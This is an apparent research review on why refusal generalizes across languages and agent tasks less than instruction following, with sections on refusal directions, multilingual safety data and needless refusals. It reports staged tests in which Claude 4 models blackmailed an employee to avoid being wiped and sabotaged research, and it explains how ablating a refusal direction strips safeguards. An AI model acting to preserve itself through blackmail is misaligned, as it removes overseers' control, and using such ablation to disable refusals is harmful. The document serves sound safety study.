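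One difference is the training method, since Slutzky and colleagues used imitation and Shen used reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) popularized the view that reinforcement learning carries over to new rules and imitation doesn't. In one of its navigation tests, the directions changed from absolute to relative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that accuracy per step under the new directions rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

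Later experiments trace much of that contrast to the training data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that SFT models had relied on fixed instruction templates, and that training on varied prompts restored transfer to new instructions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that reinforcement learning usually learns from many attempts at each problem, while SFT learns from one correct solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts at mathematics problems, SFT transferred to other kinds of reasoning about as well as reinforcement learning did. Neither study concerned safety, but their results make it risky to attribute the contrast to the training method alone.

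Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that safety transfers, either. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used a simulator to train controllers for diabetes treatment. Controllers that stayed within their safety limits during training often broke them with new patients.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used reinforcement learning to train tool-using language models to check a plan's safety before acting, then tested them on an unfamiliar benchmark. Qwen2.5 7B's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and its score on harmless tasks it didn't refuse rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Phi-4, another open model, had been overcautious before training. Its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

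A likelier explanation is that only one model was given its rules in writing. Shen's model had the limits in its instructions during training and in every test, and had to learn to obey them even when breaking them brought a greater reward. The student in the customer-record experiment had to infer its rules from examples and then recognize where they applied in a new task. Obeying a written limit is similar to following instructions, so it may generalize as helpfulness does. Refusing a harmful request is closer to what the student had to do, because the model usually has to recognize the harm without a written rule.

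One could test this explanation by adding the seven rules to the safe student's prompt and removing any mention of permissions from the instructions for Shen's model. If the safe student still did much worse on new tasks, unstated rules could not be the main cause, and the argument that safety is inherently harder to generalize would gain support. If Shen's model stopped keeping to its permissions, it would have learned to follow written limits but not when caution is needed.

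## What happens inside the model when refusal transfers or fails

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then act on that recognition. When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Tajik, counting refusals can't show which step failed, so some researchers have looked inside the models. They found that refusal works much the same way across many languages, but requests in low-resource languages often fail to trigger it. They know much less about how instruction following carries over.

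### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Such a list marks a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, so subtracting one list from another gives a direction. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.

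Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated the refusal direction separately for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They included a harmful request only if the model was inclined to refuse it, so that the difference between the two sets would reflect refusal. Each layer has its own direction, and they chose the one with the most influence on refusals.

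A difference between average activations doesn't prove that the model uses that direction to refuse. Harmful requests may also be longer than harmless ones or mention weapons more often, and the direction would reflect those differences. A causal test changes the activations along the direction as the model runs. If refusals become rarer when researchers remove the direction and more common when they strengthen it, the direction helps to produce refusals.

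### One direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues ran this test in 14 languages, with 572 machine-translated harmful requests in each. Removing the English direction made every model answer far more harmful requests in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as well. With any one of them removed, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language.

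Strengthening the English direction had the opposite effect. In most languages, Gemma stopped answering harmful requests altogether, but in Yoruba it still answered 28% of them, down from 58%. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless ones the strengthened model would also refuse.

The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel, much as languages share neurons for toxic text. So a model that refuses in both German and Thai uses much the same internal signal in each. The experiment doesn't show that English training taught the model to refuse in the other languages, because it tested only finished chat models, and Meta had collected safety data in several languages for Llama 3.1.

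### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba is clearly low-resource. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and repeated the test on Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered in each language, before and after removing one language's refusal direction.

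| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing the Bashkir direction left English refusals almost intact, and removing the Tajik direction weakened them only partly. The English and Belarusian directions had much larger effects in English and Belarusian.

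The Bashkir and Tajik columns are easy to misread. Without the Tajik direction, the model answered 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, which looks like a strong effect until one sees that it had answered 92% before. This is the same kind of ceiling effect that can distort a transfer ratio. Ivanova corrects for it by dividing the actual rise by the largest possible one:

effect = (rate after − rate before) / (100% − rate before).

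By this measure, the English direction has an effect of 7.1/8.0 = 0.89 in Tajik, and the Tajik direction has zero effect. The correction exaggerates small changes when the rate has little room to rise. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered the rate in Bashkir by 15.7 points, and dividing by the remaining 12.1 points gives an effect of −1.30.

Ivanova concludes that a direction from a language in which the model seldom refuses doesn't reliably control refusal in any language. The results for Bashkir largely support this, but the conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose direction has an effect of 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian by the same formula. The universality that Wang and colleagues reported is therefore a matter of degree.

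The method may explain much of the weakness. It needs harmful requests that the model refuses, and Qwen refused only 8% of the harmful requests in Tajik. With so few refusals to measure, the calculated direction could be poor even if Qwen used the English direction whenever it refused in Tajik.

The signal may also sit at a different depth in other languages. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests most resembled the English one in layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. These results come from one model and three languages, and Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations.

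### A shared signal that some requests don't trigger

If refusal works through a shared direction, why does the model answer so many harmful requests in Tajik? One explanation is that the means of refusing exists in every language but requests in low-resource languages don't activate it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* argues for this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measures how far harmful requests in those languages shift a model's activations along the English refusal direction:

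retained signal = (English direction · other language's direction) / (English direction · English direction).

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A value of 100% means the shift is as large as in English. The main exception to the low values was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers also found Llama's refusals somewhat better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

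This link between signal and behaviour is not consistent. The retained signal was weakest in Hausa, yet the models were more likely to begin a standard refusal in Hausa (3.6%) than in any of the other three (about 0.2%). The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that the models split some words, especially in Amharic, into many small fragments, which may distort the activations before any refusal signal forms. Their main figures come from a single layer, so they could miss a signal that has moved to another layer, as Ivanova found in Bashkir and Tajik.

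Experiments that strengthen the signal provide better evidence. When Ivanova strengthened the English direction, the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered fell from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. So the model can refuse about half of these requests when the signal is added from outside. But a strong enough signal might make it refuse anything, so this doesn't show that the model had recognized the harm.

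Wang and colleagues suggest that the signal is weak because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so poor separation can't be the whole reason. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's relatively high score to how tightly its harmful requests cluster.

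The scores fit better in Ivanova's experiment, at 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

### Strengthening what languages share

Another account focuses on the connections that carry the refusal signal through the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that contribute to refusals of harmful requests but matter less for ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they were active together or if changing one changed the other. They call these links safety pathways, and some pathways in other languages overlap with those in English.

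To test the overlap causally, they reset the shared neurons to their average activity on harmless requests. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pathways. The table shows harmful-response rates, in percent, for languages other than English.

| Model and test set | Unchanged | Random pathways reset | Shared pathways reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |
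| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 |

The shared pathways clearly matter for refusal, and much more in Qwen3 than in Llama.

Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on refusals in English and other languages, changing only the weights tied to the English pathways, less than 1% of the total. To test transfer, they left Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali out of Gemma 2 9B's fine-tuning data, one language at a time. On AdvBench-x, the average harmful-response rate in the omitted languages was 3.66% before fine-tuning and 0.66% afterwards. On MultiJail, it was 10.10% before and 3.87% afterwards. Refusal therefore improved in languages without their own training examples, although Gemma had already refused most of the requests before fine-tuning.

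Training on English refusals alone had mixed results. Gemma's average harmful-response rate fell from 3.80% to 1.16% on AdvBench-x and from 12.32% to 3.87% on MultiJail. After English training, 23.39% of Qwen3's answers on MultiJail were harmful. The paper gives a starting rate of 15.17%, but it seems to have swapped Qwen3's starting rates for the two test sets. If so, the MultiJail rate started at 22.79% and English training barely changed it.

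The safety pathways were also less essential for training than the resetting experiment suggests. In Llama, training them cut the rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%, but training an equally small set of randomly chosen pathways still cut it to 9.0%. The choice of pathways mattered far more in Qwen3, where training the safety pathways cut the rate from 28.1% to 8.3% and training random ones cut it only to 26.9%.

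Refusals on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3 and fell slightly in the other two models. The gain in safety therefore can't come mainly from refusing everything.

### An assistant that differs by language

Refusal could also weaken because the whole assistant character differs in some languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, had Qwen3-32B answer the same questions as itself and in 30 roles, such as a soldier or a genie. For each of 31 languages, they subtracted the average activations in the roles from those in the model's usual state to get a direction that points from role-playing towards the ordinary assistant.

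They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish. Two separate calculations of the direction had a similarity of 0.97 for English and 0.89 for Swahili, so chance explains little of the difference. Similarity to English tended to rise with a language's share of web pages, although Chinese, which has plenty of text, reached only 0.62. The tendency also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, less strongly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

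This may partly reflect how well the model plays roles, since it fully adopted the role in 82% of answers in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues used only the successful answers for their main results, but found the same trend when they included the rest. They had no native speakers check the translations.

The differences had little effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen3 harmful requests in nine languages, along with instructions to play an amoral character. It gave clear harmful help 51.1% of the time, and pushing its activations towards the assistant lowered this to as little as 22.9%. When they pushed away from the assistant instead, using each language's own direction led to only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than using the English direction.

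The direction in this explanation separates the assistant from other characters, rather than refusals from answers. So if the assistant character is weaker in Swahili, the model should be less helpful there as well as less likely to refuse. Yoo and colleagues didn't test ordinary requests, so their results don't show whether it is less helpful.

All of these explanations could be partly right. The causal tests support a shared mechanism, because English directions influenced refusals even in Tajik, and training the English pathways improved refusal in languages left out of that training, such as Nepali. But the tests don't explain why the mechanism responds so weakly to requests in low-resource languages. The models may have seen too little text in those languages during pretraining, too few refusals in them during fine-tuning, or both. A weak signal explains less about tool use, where restoring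 the signal left most unsafe calls unchanged in four of five models.

### A preference that reaches the user's words

If safety training taught a model only to begin some answers with an apology, it shouldn't change the model's other predictions. Nguyen tested this with messages in which a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless or a harmful task. Each message stops just before the result, and the model predicts heads or tails. The two results are equally likely, and fine-tuning normally trains a model only on the assistant's words, not the user's.

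Most base models treated the coin as roughly fair. The chat version of Qwen2.5 14B gave an 83% chance to the result that led to the harmless task, Gemma 3 27B gave 79% and Llama 3.1 8B gave 54%. This bias toward the harmless task generally grew with model size, but Gemma 3 4B was slightly biased the other way. The bias also tended to be larger for pairs of tasks where the model more strongly preferred the harmless one when asked directly.

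Olmo's published training stages show when this happened. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the tilt hardly changed during SFT and then jumped during DPO. The Think version of Olmo 3 also went through DPO but never developed the tilt. Its DPO training used rankings of reasoning quality, while Instruct's used rankings of chat answers. This suggests that the tilt came from judgements about the assistant's conduct.

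Pretraining may have made this easier, though. In the Olmo base model, activations late in the network already favoured the harmless result, but the last layers mostly cancelled this. SFT weakened that internal preference, and DPO brought it back stronger.

Harmful training data could undo the preference just as indirectly. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give reckless advice about extreme sports or money made it favour the result that led to the harmful task, although the users' messages in that data were ordinary requests.

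Harmlessness training had therefore affected something it never directly trained, which is evidence that it can change more than the wording of refusals. But all the messages were in English and used only 20 tasks, and a preference for harmless tasks doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful ones. Nguyen also leaves open whether the assistant character influences the model's predictions about other speakers or whether training has changed how the model predicts text in general. There is no matching result for helpfulness, such as one from a coin flip between a task the model does well and one it does badly.

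### How little training instruction following needs

Base models seem to contain much of what they need to follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on answers without the matching instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. Models trained on a narrow task, such as writing poetry, also responded properly to other requests, such as one for a recipe. Even adjusting a base model's word probabilities with a few handwritten rules made it follow instructions. Hewitt proposes that pretraining teaches a model how answers relate to instructions, and fine-tuning only brings this out.

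*Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a similar result from fine-tuning on text without explicit instructions. Other language models wrote that text by continuing existing passages, so it may still have contained some patterns from their behavior as assistants.

Refusal seems to depend more on what fine-tuning adds than the distinction between true and false statements does. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared internal directions in base models and their fine-tuned versions. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both, and the base model's version also worked in the fine-tuned one. The refusal direction differed, and its transfer was limited.

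These findings suggest one reason helpfulness might spread further than harmlessness. If fine-tuning only has to bring out an ability that pretraining built across many languages and kinds of text, a few English examples could be enough. Refusal would have to spread from the fine-tuning data itself. But truthfulness is only one part of helpfulness, and neither Hewitt's result nor Du's comparison measures transfer to new languages. The idea also can't explain why instruction following drops so sharply in some languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by more than half from English to the Indian languages.

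### No common test for both behaviours

Researchers have studied instruction following inside models mostly one instruction at a time. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) gives a model a list such as "fruit: mango, metal: iron" and an instruction to name the fruit. It then replaces the model's internal representation of that instruction with the representation of an instruction to name the metal. If the replacement comes after the layer where the model has processed the instruction, the answer remains "mango". This shows where the model begins to carry out an instruction, but not whether the process works the same way in other languages.

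Directions can also control instruction following. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), adding a direction for a particular format made models use that format more often, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests similar transfer by taking directions from examples with explicit instructions and applying them to new questions without those instructions. It treats each of its five conditions, which include writing in lowercase and avoiding certain punctuation, as a separate behaviour. A direction for lowercase writing is a poor counterpart to the refusal direction because it covers one small part of helpfulness.

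*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions, first checks that each model can do the tasks, because a model that can't may have no representation of the instruction to find. A missing signal in Hausa, whether for refusal or for writing a list, could therefore mean that the model doesn't understand the request.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing both behaviours in the same models. They fine-tuned five open models on mathematics and on harmful answers, and compared the resulting weight changes with those from safety training. They found no separate part of the weights for safety. In models trained specifically for safety, the changes from safety training overlapped more with those from mathematics than with those from harmful answers.

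They also could not remove harm selectively. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics mixed with harmful examples raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they removed the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the main directions of safety training, both the accuracy gain and the harm shrank.

This is consistent with the evidence for a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the largest patterns in the weights and activations, and a single direction can control refusal while accounting for very little of the total activity. But the "useful" training in their experiment was in mathematics rather than general instruction-following, and they didn't test other languages or formats.

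No study appears to have traced both refusal and instruction following inside the same model and measured how far each transfers to new languages or tasks. This leaves even simple behavioural patterns unexplained. For example, Gemma 2 9B does better than Qwen2.5 7B at both behaviours in low-resource languages. This could be because it understands those languages better, or because two separate mechanisms each happened to transfer better.

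## Adding other languages to the safety data

Adding safety examples in more languages may help a model that can refuse in any language but rarely refuses harmful requests in Tajik or Hausa. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2, this helped only slightly in low-resource languages, but later attempts with newer models have worked much better. Most of those later studies measured harmful answers more carefully than ordinary helpfulness, so it is hard to tell whether the extra languages narrow the gap between helpfulness and harmlessness or raise both.

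### Global and local harms

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an early version of Aya 23 8B in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, and scored both its helpfulness and its harmlessness. Native speakers had written about 900 harmful requests in each language and labelled each one "global" or "local". People anywhere recognize a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, but they need cultural knowledge to recognize a local one. One local example is a Filipino request to explain why the Badjao, an indigenous people, shouldn't be educated.

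A language model rephrased 100 of these requests per language to produce 5,457 safety examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The main training mix combined them with 30,000 general examples, so safety examples made up 15% of the mix. SFT on the preferred answers cut harmful answers by 56.6%, and the tuned model's answers beat the original's on 67.4% of ordinary requests. Adding DPO after SFT raised this win rate to 71%, but harmful answers fell slightly less, by 54.7%. DPO without SFT first did worse on both measures, with a win rate of 48%.

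Training in six languages therefore improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, but helpfulness was measured by win rate and harmlessness by the fall in harmful answers, so the two improvements cannot be compared directly. The experiment also did not test any languages outside the training data. Harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, where local harms became more common. Native speakers judged 56.7% of answers harmful before training and 30.5% after SFT and DPO, while GPT-4 judged 30.8% and 14.4% harmful.

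Aakanksha and colleagues varied the safety examples to test transfer between the two kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, first for local harms and then for global harms. Before training, the rates were about 26% and 36%.

| Safety examples | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 11.4 / 12.7 | 10.7 / 12.2 |
| Local harms only | 10.9 / 11.0 | 7.6 / 8.0 |
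| Both | 10.5 / 12.6 | 10.6 / 12.9 |

Training on global examples gave most of the protection against local harms that training on local examples gave. Local examples worked better even against global harms, although the difference was small before DPO. Oddly, DPO on both kinds did worse than DPO on local examples alone. The mix may have contained fewer local examples, or the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

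### Learning from the model's own English refusals

Good example answers are expensive to produce in many languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs only the harmful requests and their translations. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here both start as copies of the same model, and only the student changes.

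1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. One of them writes an answer. In the "on-policy" version of the method it is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
4. At each token of the answer, both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

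Some tokens matter more than others, since a few words such as "I cannot" can decide whether an answer is a refusal. Each token therefore gets a weight:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's first choice).

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives its first choice a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is only 0.045.

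Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested the models in these languages and six others. They counted harmful, nonsensical and irrelevant answers as failures, so their failure rate is higher than the rate of harmful answers alone. For comparison, they trained models with SFT and DPO on answers written by GPT-4o. They also tried *MPO* (2025), which trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as it does in its best language.

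The table shows failure rates averaged over ten languages, failure rates in Swahili (which was not in the training data), and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test in 15 languages. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Qwen3 8B: average, Swahili, knowledge | Llama 3 8B: average, Swahili, knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.7, 94.9, 64.7 | 21.2, 69.5, 48.2 |
| SFT | 17.1, 96.2, 59.2 | 8.5, 50.8, 17.7 |
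| DPO | 19.5, 94.9, 65.2 | 8.4, 53.3, 41.5 |
| MPO | 12.4, 72.4, 64.8 | 11.8, 14.9, 47.9 |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 9.9, 63.8, 66.9 | 2.9, 6.0, 46.6 |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 10.0, 67.6, 66.8 | 2.0, 4.1, 48.2 |

On-policy self-distillation removed 87% of Llama 3's failures in the four training languages and 91% in the six others, without lowering its knowledge score. Supervised fine-tuning also reduced its failures, but lowered its knowledge score below the 25% expected from guessing.

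After self-distillation, only 6.7% of Qwen3's Swahili answers were harmful, but 57% to 61% were nonsense or irrelevant. In one published example, the model identified the request as harmful while reasoning in English, but its Swahili answer made no sense. Training had taught it to reject the request, but it still couldn't write a usable refusal in Swahili.

Llama 3 already had much of the ability it needed before self-distillation. Giving it the teacher's English version and instruction lowered its failure rate from 21.2% to 3.8%. Self-distillation let the model behave this way without that help. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a model that already refuses well in English.

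The evidence for preserved helpfulness is weaker. Qwen3's average score on school mathematics rose from 64.9% to 74.0%, but the original model scored 51.6% in English, compared with 82.8% in Russian. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing how it presented its answers. Neither the mathematics test nor the knowledge test measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

A separate test of *MPO* suggests caution in comparing methods. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested the published MPO version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of harmful requests, but with a different judge. Outside English, the MPO version's harmful-response rate was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for Meta's original model.

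### Translating the reasoning

For models that write out their reasoning, developers must also choose the language of the reasoning in the safety examples. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, by Al Sahili, reports a five-week project in early 2026 that tested this choice on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about 1,000 safety examples. The model normally reasons in the user's language. The table shows the average share of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

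| Safety examples | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English examples alone produced about two-thirds of the largest gain, and translating the requests produced most of the rest. Translating the reasoning added only 2.1 and 1.0 points, though Al Sahili concludes that it matters. An automatic judge scored the answers, and results in Hindi were irregular, so differences this small may not appear in other models. The project didn't measure helpfulness.

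### Forty-four languages in training and sixteen left out

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports the largest test of transfer to new languages. The researchers took harmful English requests, replaced the dangerous words with labelled blanks, and translated the remaining text. They then filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms, so many harmful requests had a harmless partner with similar wording. The training data covered 44 languages and included general instructions as well as safety examples. The table shows harmful-response rates before and after SFT and DPO, excluding English.

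| Chat model | 43 training languages | 16 other languages | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% to 1.1% | 11.0% to 2.3% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% to 2.0% | 16.0% to 2.1% | 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% to 2.8% | 15.1% to 3.3% | 0.55 |

Olmo's ratio could not have exceeded 0.70, because the omitted languages started with fewer harmful answers.

Some languages left out of the training data have close relatives in it, as Bosnian does in Croatian and Serbian. But harmful answers also fell sharply in Basque and Georgian, which are not closely related to any widely spoken language. Transfer to Hausa was weaker, with the rate of harmful answers falling from 11.1% to 6.9% in Apertus and from 8.7% to 3.6% in Llama. In Amharic, Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though it was trained on the language. It may have understood too little Amharic before training to give harmful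 answers.

There is no matching result for helpfulness in the omitted languages. In English, scores on the instruction-following test IFEval fell by about one point for Apertus and Llama and five for Olmo. Scores on school mathematics fell by 7 to 16 points.

The researchers also trained Apertus from its base model, with and without the general instructions, which made up 73.5% of the full mix. After SFT, its harmful-response rate outside English was 3.3% with the general instructions and 3.0% without, so a large amount of helpfulness data didn't undo refusal when the model learned both together. Its English IFEval score rose from 16.6% in the base model to 46.8% with safety data alone and 67.8% with the full mix. The safety data included many harmless requests with answers, which probably explains why it improved instruction following.

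### Languages with little pretraining text

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and were more pessimistic. They argue, based partly on Shen and colleagues' work on Llama 2, that fine-tuning methods bring only marginal gains in languages that make up little of a model's pretraining data.

Newer results in Swahili suggest that conclusion is too broad. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that training on data that included Swahili reduced harmful answers from 16.8% to 2.6% in Llama 3.1 and from 20.3% to 1.0% in Olmo. Llama 3 also improved greatly through self-distillation without any Swahili examples. Qwen3 gave unusable answers, which fits the review's argument better. Safety data can teach a model to refuse in a language it partly knows, but a few thousand harmful requests aren't enough to teach it the language.

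Data quality also matters. Among the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, one on Hindi found that 40,000 carefully filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another, models learned refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and their harmful answers to jailbreak prompts rose by up to 16.6 points. Ambiguous refusals in the training data caused the increase, and filtering them out reduced it. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, as it did in Gemma 3 1B, so adding only helpfulness data in a new language can widen the gap between helpfulness and harmlessness.

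### The cost in needless refusals

*How I Aligned Your Model* measured needless refusals using the harmless requests paired with its harmful test requests. The table shows percentages for each original chat model, after SFT, and after DPO.

| Model | Harmful answers outside English | Needless refusals in English | Needless refusals outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 20.8 / 10.2 / 6.2 | 10.3 / 13.4 / 6.3 |
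| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 / 3.0 / 1.3 | 33.0 / 16.4 / 7.7 | 23.2 / 13.5 / 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 / 1.7 / 2.0 | 6.4 / 6.4 / 5.8 | 4.5 / 14.1 / 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 / 4.3 / 2.9 | 10.3 / 10.3 / 10.1 | 2.7 / 28.4 / 19.8 |

Both versions of Apertus ended with fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. Llama gave far fewer harmful answers with almost no lasting increase in needless refusals. DPO probably helped because its training data included many harmless requests. In 91% of the DPO pairs for Apertus, a helpful answer was preferred to a needless refusal, because after SFT the model rarely gave a harmful answer that could form a safety pair.

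Some of the refusals counted as needless may be justified. When safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample of the requests, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. But Olmo was tested on the same requests before and after training, so doubtful labels can't by themselves explain the increase in its needless refusals. Outside English, its needless refusals rose by 17.1 points while its harmful-response rate fell by 18.6. Its needless refusals in English hardly changed, so testing only in English would have missed the increase.

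## Training data meant to carry good conduct from chat to agents

Developers can extend safety data to new kinds of work as well as to new languages. Anthropic saw the need in 2025, when its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in staged tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. In one test, a model reading a company's emails learned that an employee was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training data in response. Training on ordinary conversations, and even on invented stories, improved the models' conduct in these tests.

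The tests cover more than refusal, because the model chooses blackmail without being asked, to protect a goal it was given.

### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the bad conduct. Training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction.

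They think the third is mainly responsible. Nearly all the harmlessness training for Claude 4 used chats without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character.

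The case against the other two explanations is weaker. It rests partly on experiments in which further reinforcement learning improved the models' conduct. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiments can't show what training for other abilities does. Better safety data might also reduce harmful conduct regardless of what caused it.

If missing data was the cause, these failures don't show that harmlessness is harder to generalize than helpfulness. Kutasov and colleagues point out that developers are rapidly adding new kinds of tasks to train their models' abilities, and that standard harmlessness data may no longer cover them.

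### Examples with and without ethical reasoning

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote the responses, and the researchers kept only those in which it did not take the harmful action. For a second version of the data, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then removed these instructions before training. These responses discussed ethics more than the first set did.

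A third dataset contained only advice. In one example, a security expert for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. The user faces the dilemma, and Claude only has to give a thoughtful answer.

The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

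| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

(Anthropic's summary gives zero for the advice data, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.)

The advice data did as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment of conduct. Training on test-like scenarios can make a test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

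Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, since every example in both sets showed good behaviour. But the added instructions also included requests for openness and respect for rules, so the two sets differed in more than the amount of reasoning.

Much of the saving in data may come from better answers rather than from the switch to advice. As a last step in preparing the advice data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of harmful conduct was 19%, barely below the starting rate. The researchers mention no such rewriting for the test-like scenarios.

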